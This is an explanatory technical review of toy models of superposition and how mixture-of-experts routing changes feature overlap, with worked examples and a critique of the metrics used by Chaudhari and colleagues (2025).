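# Toy models of superposition with mixture-of-experts layers

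## What is superposition, and why might experts reduce it?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that researchers train on invented data to study how larger networks might store information. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number stands for one property that a network could find useful, such as a curve at some spot in an image or a particular person's name in a sentence. The network has to pass this list through a layer with fewer dimensions than the list has entries, then rebuild the list. Superposition occurs when the network keeps more properties than the layer has dimensions by letting them overlap.

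Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained the toy model that later work builds on. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, split its narrow layer into several smaller ones, called experts, and added a router that picks which of them run on a given input. The 2022 paper had already predicted, with a short argument, that such a split would reduce superposition.

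Research on superposition is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal parts. This would be far easier if every neuron responded to one recognisable thing. Some do, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical example, a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. When neurons are polysemantic, researchers can't list everything a network represents just by listing its neurons. Elhage and colleagues cared about this for safety reasons, because a full list would bring researchers much closer to showing that a network does not contain the machinery for some harmful behaviour.

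The things on the list are called features. There is no settled definition of a feature in a real network. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", which they admitted is slightly circular. The toy model avoids this problem because its data is synthetic. Each feature is one independent coordinate of the input, and the researchers know exactly how many there are.

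### The dense toy model

The original model is dense in the sense that all of it runs on every input. Its input x has n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A feature is therefore active with probability p = 1 − S, its density. The toy data includes this sparsity because most features in real data seem to be rare. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

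A matrix W squeezes the n features into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The vector b, called the bias, adds a constant to each output. Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

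L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The loss is the squared error of each feature's reconstruction, multiplied by that feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over features and inputs. Importance represents how much a feature helps a network with its task, since some features help much more than others.

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in the hidden space that stores feature i. The diagonal entry ‖Wᵢ‖² of the matrix WᵀW is the strength with which feature i is recovered in the output. It is about 1 for a feature that the model represents and about 0 for one that it ignores. The off-diagonal entry Wⱼ·Wᵢ is the amount of feature i that leaks into the reconstruction of feature j, which is called interference. Interference is zero when the two directions are orthogonal, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that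 fit grows exponentially with m, and superposition is the use of these directions to store more than m features. If the model leaves a feature out, the bias can still output that feature's average value, which is p/2 for this data, whatever the input.

### Why the ReLU makes the difference

Without the ReLU, the model never gains by superposing. Elhage and colleagues adapted an older analysis of linear networks to show why. For a linear model, and with inputs drawn from a bell curve, the loss behaves like

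Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

They use "feature benefit" for the drop in the left-hand sum as the model represents more features more fully. The right-hand sum is the penalty for interference. The smallest example of how the two balance has two equally important features and a single hidden dimension, with weights w₁ and w₂. The arithmetic is not in the paper but follows from the formula. The loss is (1 − w₁²)² + (1 − w₂²)² + 2w₁²w₂², which rearranges to 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)², so it can never fall below 1. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other reaches that minimum, while storing both at full strength gives a loss of 2. If one feature matters more than the other, the best linear solution is to keep only that one.

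Notice that the interference term is squared, so a negative leak costs a linear model as much as a positive one. The ReLU breaks this symmetry. Elhage and colleagues sorted the loss by how many features are active at once and pointed out that, when features are very sparse, inputs with no active feature or exactly one dominate. Inputs with none only penalise positive biases. For inputs with one active feature, at the value 1, the loss becomes

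Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU turns the leak into zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature, so negative interference adds no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive leaks by pushing them below zero. It weakens the real signal a little, but somewhat larger weights can make up for that.

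The simplest arrangement that exploits this is the antipodal pair, which stores two features in one dimension as exact opposites, W = [1, −1]. Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 0.6. The hidden value is 0.6, the expansion gives (0.6, −0.6), and the ReLU returns (0.6, 0), which is correct. If only the second feature is active, with the same value, the hidden value is −0.6 and the output is (0, 0.6), which is also correct. Recovery fails when both are active. At (1, 1) the hidden value is 0 and the output is (0, 0), so both features are lost. At (0.9, 0.5) the output is (0.4, 0).

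The harm from interference depends on how often both features are active together. With p = 0.1, two independent features are both active on 1% of inputs, while exactly one is active on 18%. A model that stores both features in one dimension handles the 18% without error and fails on the 1%, whereas a model that gives the dimension to one feature loses the other every time it occurs. If both features are always active, sharing the dimension is useless. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, and the ReLU lets the model benefit from that sparsity.

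The same logic applies when a model stores more features, but the features interfere with each other more. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored the top four as two antipodal pairs and still ignored the fifth. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. The corners are 72 degrees apart, so each feature has two neighbours that leak into it positively (a dot product of about 0.31, if the directions have length 1) and two more distant features that leak into it negatively (about −0.81). The positive leaks now add error to the output, so negative biases become useful for suppressing them.

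### Twenty features in five dimensions

The first experiment in the 2022 paper uses n = 20 features and m = 5 hidden dimensions. Importance falls by 30% from each feature to the next (Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ), so the twentieth feature is only slightly more than a thousandth as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues trained separate models at several sparsity levels, with all features in a model equally sparse. For each feature, they measured the length of its direction, which shows whether the model represents it, and the total overlap of the other features' directions with it, which shows whether it shares dimensions with them.

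The linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, as the argument above implies it must. The ReLU model did the same when features were always active. As sparsity rose, it began to represent more features. The less important ones went into superposition first, as antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. With further sparsity, more important features also began to share dimensions, and the pairs gave way to more crowded arrangements. At the sparsest settings, every feature was in superposition. A larger model, with 80 features and 20 dimensions, showed essentially the same pattern.

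These models can ignore a feature, store it in a shared direction, or give it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a small change in a feature's sparsity or importance seemed to switch it abruptly from one of these outcomes to another, and they called this a phase change, a term from physics. They supported this observation with an exact calculation for the smallest models. The calculation becomes important for models with experts, where the sharpness of the change is in dispute.

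The basic findings are about as well established as any in this field. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of them, mostly before publication, and others did so afterwards. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far the findings carry over to real networks. They expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less sure about the tidy geometry.

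"Monosemantic" strictly describes a neuron that responds to a single feature, and this model's hidden layer has no neurons in that sense. The layer has no activation function of its own, so rotating the whole hidden space leaves the outputs unchanged, and nothing ties a feature to a particular hidden unit. Chaudhari and colleagues say they use the word more loosely, for features with little or no interference, so by "more monosemantic" they mean "less superposed".

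### What a mixture-of-experts layer is

In a mixture-of-experts layer, only part of the network runs on each input. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the idea back about three decades. Its modern form comes from a 2017 design by Noam Shazeer and others, whose largest model had 131,072 experts. In today's language models, the experts usually replace the feed-forward layer, a block of neurons that processes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

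The layer contains E experts, each a small network with its own weights, and a router. In the standard design the router is just a matrix Wʳ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the input gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

s = Wʳx

gₑ = exp(sₑ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores, which is called top-k routing, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight gₑ. (Some designs, including the toy model of Chaudhari and colleagues, first rescale the k chosen gate weights so that they sum to one.) Gradient-based training can't adjust the router through the choice of experts, which is all-or-nothing, but it can do so through the gate weights of the chosen experts, which vary smoothly with their scores.

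Mixture-of-experts layers are attractive because they save computation. A layer with eight experts that runs two of them per token holds four times as many expert weights as it uses for that token. Fedus and colleagues stress that this saving holds on actual hardware because the layer skips whole matrices. Networks that leave out scattered individual weights save just as much in theory, but often not in practice, because current chips are built for regular blocks of numbers.

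Routers tend to send nearly all inputs to a few experts, and an expert that receives no inputs learns nothing. Designers therefore often add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that pushes the router to spread inputs across experts. The common form, which Chaudhari and colleagues also use in part of their work, is αE Σₑ fₑPₑ, where E is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of inputs that go to expert e, Pₑ is the average gate probability that the router assigns to it, and α is a small constant (0.01 in their case). With one expert per input, the penalty is α if the experts are used equally and αE if a single expert receives every input with a gate probability of 1.

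### The 2022 prediction

Elhage and colleagues brought up experts while asking how to get rid of superposition. In their toy models, penalizing the size of the hidden activations easily removes superposition but raises the loss. They expected this to be a bad trade-off in a language model. Language models represent people so obscure that their names appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, and a network with a fixed number of neurons benefits greatly from having such rare features share neurons.

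They got around this by proposing that developers are limited by computation rather than by the number of neurons. In an ordinary layer the two limits are equivalent, because every neuron is computed on every input, whether or not it is needed. If a feature occurs in one input out of a thousand and has a neuron to itself, the network computes that neuron a thousand times and uses it once. Superposition exploits this gap between how rarely features occur and how often neurons run by having the neuron represent other features as well.

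Experts partly close the gap between the number of features and the number of neurons by running each neuron less often. Neurons that deal with German aren't needed on French text, so a network that keeps them in a separate block can skip that block. If a layer runs one block in ten, it can have ten times as many neurons for about the same computation. With more neurons available and less computation wasted on inactive ones, the network gains less from making features share neurons.

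Elhage and colleagues considered an extreme case, which they called too optimistic, in which a neuron uses compute only when it is active. Suppose one neuron represents three independent features, each present in 1% of inputs. That neuron is active on about 2.97% of inputs. Three separate neurons would each be active on 1%, for a total of 3%. Splitting the shared neuron therefore takes almost no extra compute, and the small difference comes entirely from inputs where two or more of the features occur together, which the shared neuron would have mixed up anyway. Superposition would then have no advantage, so they concluded that mixture-of-experts models should show less of it than dense models.

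*Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that the evidence for its conclusion is thin. Its "preliminary investigations" compared kinds of superposition by how much each reduced the loss for a given frequency of activation. The results seemed to suggest that superposition was not the best choice on that measure, though in the limit it became as good as dedicated dimensions. The paper gives no figures for this and reports no experiment with a router. It presents experts as a reason to think that competitive networks without superposition might be possible, but does not recommend them as the way forward. It also suggests that superposition could explain why mixture-of-experts models had disappointed, because dense networks had already captured much of the gain by other means. That remark has dated badly, since Chaudhari and colleagues list Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini as leading mixture-of-experts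 models.

The prediction also depends on sparsity coming in blocks, meaning that the features one expert holds tend to be needed on the same inputs. An expert's neurons run together or not at all, so there is no saving otherwise. German vocabulary and German grammar meet this condition, but it is less obvious that the features of trained models do. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), the features most closely aligned with a single expert in such models often span unrelated concepts. This is evidence against the idea that each expert handles one topic. It does not refute the prediction, because an expert could hold unrelated features and still represent each one cleanly. In line with this, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that a single neuron inside an expert was often enough to identify a concept almost perfectly, while dense models did worse.

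The toy data meet this condition even less well, because their features occur independently and so don't form blocks for a router to find. This hardly matters at extreme sparsity, because a router can send an input with only one active feature to whichever expert represents that feature. But the first illustrations by Chaudhari and colleagues use twenty features with a density of 0.1. About 61% of these inputs contain two or more active features (a binomial calculation), so a router that can choose only one expert will often have to leave out one active feature to represent another.

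Chaudhari and colleagues restate the 2022 argument and add a geometrical one. A feature that the router sends to one expert shares dimensions only with the other features in that expert, so fewer features can interfere with it. This is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because each expert also has fewer dimensions. If 20 features and 6 dimensions are divided equally among three experts, each expert has between six and seven features for its 2 dimensions, which is the same ratio as before. However, the router can change how often an expert receives a feature. If a feature occurs in 1% of all inputs, and the router sends all of those inputs to an expert that handles 10% of the traffic, the feature occurs in 10% of that expert's inputs. The dense toy model showed that when features are less sparse, the model benefits less from having them share dimensions and more from giving individual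 features their own.

The prediction of "less superposition" also depends on what the routed network is compared with. Elhage and colleagues argued for it at equal computation, where the routed network has many more neurons in total than the dense one and so starts with more space. A stronger claim is that a routed network has less superposition even when both networks have the same total number of hidden dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues make both comparisons with their routed toy model, matching total dimensions in one set of experiments and active dimensions in another.

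## How is the routed toy model built, and how is superposition counted in it?

The routed toy model of Chaudhari and colleagues consists of E small copies of the dense autoencoder, each with its own weights and m hidden dimensions, plus a router. The synthetic data is the same as before. The router picks experts for each input, and every chosen expert receives all n features, so any expert can store any feature, and several can store the same one.

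### One input, step by step

An input x passes through four operations:

g = softmax(Wʳx)

hᵉ = Wᵉx

x′ᵉ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀhᵉ + bᵉ)

x′ = Σₑ wₑ x′ᵉ

Only the k experts with the highest gate probabilities gₑ run. Each compresses the input to m numbers and expands them back to n. The model multiplies each expert's output by a gate weight wₑ and adds up the results. The gate weight is the expert's gate probability divided by the sum of the gate probabilities of the k chosen experts.

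The following example, which is not from the paper, has four features, three experts with one hidden dimension each, and all biases set to zero. The first expert stores features 1 and 2 as an antipodal pair, W¹ = [1, −1, 0, 0]. The second does the same with features 3 and 4, W² = [0, 0, 1, −1], and the third stores only feature 1, W³ = [1, 0, 0, 0]. The input is (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0). If the router's scores are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

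With k = 1, only the first expert runs. Its hidden value is 0.8 and its output is (0.8, 0, 0, 0), which reconstructs feature 1 perfectly but misses feature 3. With k = 2, the second expert also runs and outputs (0, 0, 0.4, 0), which reconstructs feature 3 perfectly. But the gate weights are now 0.73 and 0.27, so the model's output is about (0.58, 0, 0.11, 0), which is too low for both features.

This happens because the model averages its experts' outputs. When k is larger than 1, a feature is recovered at full strength only if all the chosen experts store it, or if those that do store it output more than its true value. If two experts have equal gate weights and only one stores the feature, that expert needs ‖Wᵢᵉ‖² = 2 to return the correct value, whereas a dense model needs 1. This affects some measures of superposition, which take a squared length of 1 to mean one feature. The experts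 also can't cancel each other's errors by subtraction, because each applies its ReLU before the averaging and so outputs nothing below zero, which means an expert that correctly outputs zero can only dilute another's false signal.

When k = 1, the single gate weight is a number divided by itself, so it is always 1. The router's scores then affect the output only by deciding which expert runs.

The router has no bias term, so doubling every feature value doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice of expert therefore depends on the features' relative sizes. The lack of a bias also means that all the experts tie when every feature is zero. Such inputs are common in sparse data, making up about 12% of the total with 20 features and a density of 0.1.

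### The loss, and an inconsistency about balancing

Training minimises the same importance-weighted squared error as in the dense model, computed on the averaged output x′. If an expert does not represent a feature that is active in its input, the best it can do for that feature is output a constant through its bias. Each expert has its own bias vector, so this constant can match the feature's average over the inputs that the expert receives.

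In the experiments on phase changes, Chaudhari and colleagues vary importance differently, by multiplying the last feature's value by r so that it ranges from 0 to r. Elhage and colleagues multiplied only the feature's error. Ignoring the scaled feature adds r² times as much loss as ignoring an ordinary one. Its larger values also interfere more with the features that share a dimension with it, which weighting the loss alone would not cause. The two methods therefore affect the model in the same direction but are not equivalent.

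The paper is inconsistent about when the loss included a load-balancing penalty. According to its model description, the superposition experiments used reconstruction error alone. The phase-change experiments supposedly follow the same setup, but according to the caption of their main figure, they used a load-balancing loss. The paper links to its code, which should show which loss each run used.

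The discrepancy matters because all of the phase-change experiments have k = 1. The gate weight is then always 1, so the router's only source of gradient would be a penalty, which pushes it towards even use of the experts. Without the penalty, a router that follows the published formulas would keep its random initial weights while the experts adapted to whatever inputs they received.

### Equal total dimensions or equal active dimensions

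A routed model has E·m hidden dimensions but uses only k·m of them on any one input, whereas a dense model uses all its dimensions every time. A dense model can therefore match a routed one in total or active dimensions, but not both unless all the experts run.

When Chaudhari and colleagues measure superposition, they give the dense and mixture-of-experts models the same total number of dimensions. Their main comparison uses n = 100 equally important features and compares a dense model with 20 dimensions to three ways of dividing 20 dimensions among experts. The parameter counts below follow from these sizes.

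| Model | Total dimensions | Active dimensions | Weights inside experts | Biases | Router weights | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, m = 20 | 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 4 experts, m = 5, k = 1 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 2,800 |
| 10 experts, m = 2, k = 2 | 20 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 experts, m = 1, k = 5 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

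The four models have equal total dimensions, although the paper describes them as having equal total parameters. They have the same number of weights for storing features, but every expert also has a bias for each of the 100 features, and the router has 100 weights per expert. With 20 experts, the routed model has almost three times as many parameters as the dense one.

Matching total dimensions tests whether routing changes how a network uses a fixed amount of storage. If the routed model has less superposition, the reason can't be that it had more dimensions for storing features. But it must reconstruct each input with only four or five dimensions, while the dense model can use 20. For that reason alone it should lose some accuracy, so this comparison isn't much use for measuring how much accuracy a network loses to routing when the amount of computation is fixed.

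The phase diagrams compare models with the same number of active dimensions instead. The baseline is a dense model with two or three features and one or two hidden dimensions. The routed versions add more experts of the same size, up to one per feature, and run only one expert per input. This is the comparison that the 2022 argument was about, but it doesn't separate the effect of routing from the effect of size. With three features, three experts and two dimensions per expert, the routed model has six dimensions in total, twice as many as it needs to give every feature its own. A reduction in superposition could therefore come from the extra dimensions, although the router limits how the model can use them, since one expert has to handle each input.

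### Norm and interference

The two basic measures are the ones that Elhage and colleagues used for the dense model, applied to one expert at a time. The norm ‖Wᵢᵉ‖, the length of the direction that stores feature i in expert e, shows how fully the expert represents the feature. The interference score is

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢᵉ · Wⱼᵉ)²

where Ŵᵢᵉ is the direction of feature i rescaled to length 1. The score projects every other feature in the expert onto this direction, squares the results and adds them up. It is 0 if feature i is orthogonal to everything else. At 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate the direction as strongly as feature i itself does.

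Each feature in an antipodal pair of unit vectors scores 1. Each feature in a regular pentagon has a dot product of about 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the other two, so it scores 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 1.5.

The interference score squares overlaps, so it treats positive and negative overlap alike, even though the ReLU removes negative leaks when only one feature is active. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a score of 1, yet the model reconstructs it without error whenever its partner is absent. The score therefore describes the geometry of the weights, and the loss is needed to measure how much harm that geometry does. The score should also be read together with the norm, because it uses unit directions, and a feature that the expert practically ignores, with a length of 0.001, can still have a high score.

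### Dimensionality and capacity

Feature dimensionality combines the two measures into one number:

Dᵢᵉ = ‖Wᵢᵉ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢᵉ · Wⱼᵉ)²

The sum in the denominator now includes feature i itself, which contributes ‖Wᵢᵉ‖², so the denominator is the squared norm plus the interference score. A feature with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1, and each half of an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each feature in a pentagon has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, so the five add up to 2, the number of dimensions the pentagon occupies. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities in their trained models also add up to m when the features are packed efficiently.

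Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied the same quantity under the name of capacity and worked out why the pattern holds. They wrote it as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

which becomes the formula for dimensionality when both halves of the fraction are divided by ‖Wᵢ‖². They proved that the capacities of all features can never add up to more than m. The proof starts from the n × n matrix WᵀW and rescales each of its rows to length 1. The capacity of feature i is then the square of the ith entry in row i, or in geometrical terms, the squared component of a unit vector along the ith coordinate axis. All the rows lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because W has only m rows. A unit vector in a subspace can't have a larger component along an axis than the length of that axis's own projection onto the subspace. And the squared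 lengths of these projections, added up over all n axes, equal the dimension of the subspace.

They also found exactly which weight matrices reach the limit. In these matrices, features form groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, and the directions within each group are spread evenly enough that no direction in the subspace is favoured. Antipodal pairs and pentagons are both examples. Experts resemble these groups because features in different experts can't overlap inside an expert's hidden space. But a routed model can store the same feature in several experts, while each feature in an efficient dense matrix belongs to only one group.

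Treating capacity as a limited budget also explains in general when features share dimensions. Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss. At the optimum, added capacity must lower the loss at the same rate for every feature with partial capacity, since otherwise moving capacity between them would lower it further. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if added capacity would lower the loss faster than this common rate even when the feature already has a full dimension, and it gets no capacity if the rate would be lower even starting from zero. Sharing can be optimal if added capacity brings diminishing returns, but if returns increase, every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

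Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a model that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. The returns in that model depend on kurtosis, a measure of how often a variable takes extreme values, and sharing occurs only above a kurtosis of 3. For features that are drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero and are active with probability p, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible once p is below 0.6. As a feature's importance increases, its capacity jumps from 0 to 1 if inputs are denser than this, but rises gradually if they are sparser. Gradual transitions can therefore appear in a dense model with a different activation function and task, as well as in a routed model. In the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, capacity stays close to 1/2 over a wide region, which corresponds to antipodal pairs.

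### What the total dimensionality can't detect

Each expert has its own upper limit of m, so the dimensionalities in a routed model can add up to at most E·m. Chaudhari and colleagues found that their dense and routed models both come close to their limits, and concluded that routed models pack features as efficiently as dense ones with the same total parameters.

For small experts, this finding carries very little information. In an expert with a single hidden dimension, the direction of feature i is a single number aᵢ, and the feature's dimensionality simplifies to aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ². These fractions add up to 1 unless all the numbers are zero. The model with 20 one-dimensional experts therefore has a total of exactly 20, whether its weights are trained or random.

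Slightly larger experts also come close to the limit without training. With 100 features and expert weights drawn at random from a bell curve, an approximate calculation gives a total of about 1.98 for m = 2 and 4.8 for m = 5. Random directions are spread fairly evenly when there are many more features than dimensions, and efficiency requires only an even spread. For the dense model with m = 20, random weights would reach only about 17, so a total close to 20 is some evidence of what training achieved.

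Dimensionality also doesn't change when all the weights shrink by the same factor, as Scherlis and colleagues pointed out for capacity. An expert whose weights are all a thousandth of their normal size counts as much toward the total as a working one, and so does an expert the router never picks.

Duplicates are another blind spot. Consider two features and two experts with one dimension each, with k = 1, and compare three things that the experts might store:

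| Weights of the two experts | Interference score of stored features | Total dimensionality | Features per dimension | Distinct features stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, −1] and [1, −1] | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 0] and [0, 1] | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| [1, 0] and [1, 0] | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, both experts store the same antipodal pair. In the middle row, each expert stores one feature. In the bottom row, both store feature 1 and the model loses feature 2. Total dimensionality is 2 in every case. This total is the sum of each feature's dimensionality in every expert that stores it, so half a dimension for feature 1 in each of two experts counts the same as one whole dimension.

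These arrangements have different errors when both features are active. If the features have values a and b, with a larger, an antipodal pair returns (a − b, 0), which has a squared error of 2b². If each expert keeps one feature and the router picks the expert for the larger one, the output is (a, 0) and the error is only b². A router whose scores are the two feature values does this. Both arrangements reconstruct inputs with one active feature perfectly. The clean split is therefore strictly better, provided the router sends each input to the expert for its larger feature.

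Features per dimension, the last measure in the paper, distinguishes the superposed pairs from the clean split, but it equals 1 for both the clean split and the wasteful duplicate. Counting the distinct features a routed model has stored requires checking, for each feature, whether at least one expert represents it.

Every measure calculated from weights alone may also overstate the interference in an expert, because it shows how much interference there would be on unselected data. Scherlis and colleagues showed that capacity equals the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reconstruction, (WᵀWx)ᵢ, if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The synthetic data as a whole meets this condition, but a single expert's inputs generally don't, because the router has selected them. If an expert stores features 1 and 2 in the same dimension but never receives an input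 with feature 2 active, their overlap causes no errors. The interference score and the dimensionality would both still classify the two features as superposed.

### Features per dimension

In the dense model, Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of represented features by adding up the squares of all the entries in W. This quantity, the squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F, is the sum of the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖². Each represented feature contributes about 1 and each ignored feature about 0. They plotted m/‖W‖²_F, the number of dimensions per feature. Chaudhari and colleagues turn the fraction over and average it across experts:

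(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖²_F / m

Here pₑ is how much the model uses expert e. A dense model has one expert that always runs, so the formula reduces to ‖W‖²_F / m. A value above 1 means the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

The paper marks a value of 1 as monosemantic, but a model can have this value without representing any feature cleanly. When features are equally important and always active, no feature's direction is favoured, and Elhage and colleagues note that the model then uses arbitrary directions. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, it could recover every feature at a fifth of its full strength. The squared lengths would add up to 100 × 0.2 = 20, which gives one feature per dimension, even though each feature has a dimensionality of only 0.2. Negative biases raise the count. If a feature's bias is −0.1, its squared length has to be 1.1 for the model to return a value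 of 1 correctly, so it counts as 1.1 features.

Weighting by pₑ makes sense because it prevents an expert that never runs from affecting the result. But pₑ depends on where the model sends empty inputs, those with no active features. With 100 features, about 37% of inputs are empty at a density of 0.01, and about 90% at 0.001. All the experts tie on these inputs. If the code always breaks ties the same way, the usage figures at high sparsity mostly reflect which expert receives the empty inputs, and the average mostly reflects that expert's weights. Breaking ties at random or leaving out empty inputs would avoid the problem.

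A larger difficulty is that the paper defines pₑ as the expected probability that the model uses expert e, then equates this with the expert's average renormalised gate weight. The two are equal when k = 1, because the chosen expert has a gate weight of 1 and the others have 0. They differ when k is larger, because gate weights sum to 1 on each input, and so do their averages, while frequencies of use sum to k because k experts run each time.

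If every expert has the same ratio c of features to dimensions, using frequencies of use in the formula gives (1/k) · k · c = c, as expected of an average. Using average gate weights gives c/k. With k = 5 and two features per dimension in each expert, the second result is 0.4, well below the line that is supposed to mark monosemantic representation.

Because the model averages the experts' outputs, using gate weights instead of frequencies also gives a reasonable quantity, though it is different from superposition within experts. Suppose an input has a single active feature i and biases are zero. The final output multiplies the feature by Σₑ wₑ‖Wᵢᵉ‖². Summing this over all features gives roughly the number of features the combined output can recover, and the formula with gate weights divides this number by k·m, the number of active dimensions.

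An example with two one-dimensional experts shows the difference. Both run on every input (k = 2) with equal gate weights. In one version, which has complete superposition, both experts store the antipodal pair [1, −1], so both return (0, 0) when the two features are equally active. In the other, which has no superposition, the experts store [√2, 0] and [0, √2]. Each keeps a single feature at twice the usual squared length, and averaging halves the output, so the model reconstructs every input perfectly. But every expert in both versions has a squared Frobenius norm of 2, so the formula gives both versions the same value, which is 2 with frequencies of use and 1 with gate weights.

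The dimensionalities of individual features distinguish the two versions because they don't depend on the overall scale of the weights. They are 1/2 for the antipodal pairs and 1 for the separate features. When k is above 1, a histogram of these values would be better evidence than features per dimension. In the 100-feature comparison, k goes from 1 with four experts to 2 with ten and 5 with twenty. If the experiments used gate weights, dividing by k would by itself tend to lower the measured superposition as the number of experts grows. This ambiguity affects every model except the dense one and the one with four experts.

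## How do expert count, top-k and feature sparsity change what each expert holds?

When Chaudhari and colleagues split a layer into experts, each expert stored its features with less overlap than the dense model did. They found this in a small example with 20 features and in a larger set of experiments with 100 features, where they varied feature sparsity and the number of experts. The reduction in overlap is clear, but its cause is hard to identify because the models differ in several ways at once.

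### Six dimensions, whole or split in three

In the small example, each feature is active with probability 0.1, and importance falls as 0.7ⁱ. The dense model has six hidden dimensions. The routed model has three experts with two dimensions each and runs one expert per input. The dense model represents 10 of the 20 features and the routed model represents 8, which Chaudhari and colleagues call roughly the same number. The norms are also similar, but features interfere far less inside the experts than in the dense model.

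Some of this drop in interference comes simply from storing fewer features. Suppose N features have directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with N at least as large as m. The squares of all their dot products, counting each direction with itself, add up to at least N²/m. (The eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to N, at most m of them are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when those m are equal.) Removing the N self-products and dividing by N gives the lowest possible average interference score:

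N/m − 1

This minimum is 0.67 for 10 features in six dimensions and 0.33 for 8 features. A dense model could therefore halve its minimum interference just by dropping two features. Dividing the 8 features among three experts, in groups of three, three and two, gives a minimum of 0.375, which is slightly worse than leaving the layer whole. Trained models may not reach these minimums, because the ReLU favors antipodal pairs. But if the models use only pairs and single features, the average falls from 0.8 to 0.5 whether or not the layer is divided. The paper doesn't include these calculations. Because the two models store different numbers of features, the example can't show how much of the difference between them is due to routing.

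Routing changes which features can interfere with each other. A table of the dot products between all stored features, sorted by expert, has three blocks along its diagonal, one per expert, and zeros everywhere else, because features in different experts share no dimensions. With k = 1, these zeros describe the output exactly. Only one expert contributes to it, so a feature in one expert can't create a false signal through another.

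With k = 2, the nonzero gate weights matter as well as the zeros, because the gate weights of the two chosen experts must add up to one. Suppose the first expert stores feature 1, the second stores feature 3, and their router scores are 2x₁ and 2x₃. If x₁ is 0.5 and x₃ is 0.1, the first expert has a gate weight of 0.69. If x₃ rises to 0.9, that gate weight falls to 0.31, and the output for feature 1 shrinks by more than half although x₁ hasn't changed. Feature 3 therefore distorts feature 1 through the gates even though the two share no dimension. The measures of interference described earlier don't capture this effect because they use only the experts' weights.

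Even with k = 1, features in different experts compete to have their expert chosen. In the small example, if the experts store three, three and two distinct features, a feature in one of the larger experts has five stored features outside its own expert. When it is active, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of those five is also active, and the router can't choose both experts. In the dense model, when a feature in an antipodal pair is active, its partner is also active only 10% of the time. The routed model therefore has less interference but more often leaves out a feature it has stored. Storing an important feature in more than one expert can reduce these omissions, but it leaves less space for other features.

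### Four models with a hundred features

In the larger experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues train the four 100-feature models introduced earlier, each with 20 hidden dimensions in total, at a range of sparsity levels. They plot features per dimension against 1/(1 − S), which is 1 when features are always active and grows as they become rarer. The dense model has the most features per dimension, followed by the models with 4, 10 and 20 experts. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that features become more monosemantic as the number of experts increases.

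The abstract attributes greater monosemanticity to greater network sparsity, meaning a smaller k/E. This experiment doesn't test that claim among the routed models, because it deliberately keeps k/E about the same, at 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25. The model with 10 experts has the smallest k/E, but the one with 20 experts has the least measured superposition, so something other than k/E must produce the ordering.

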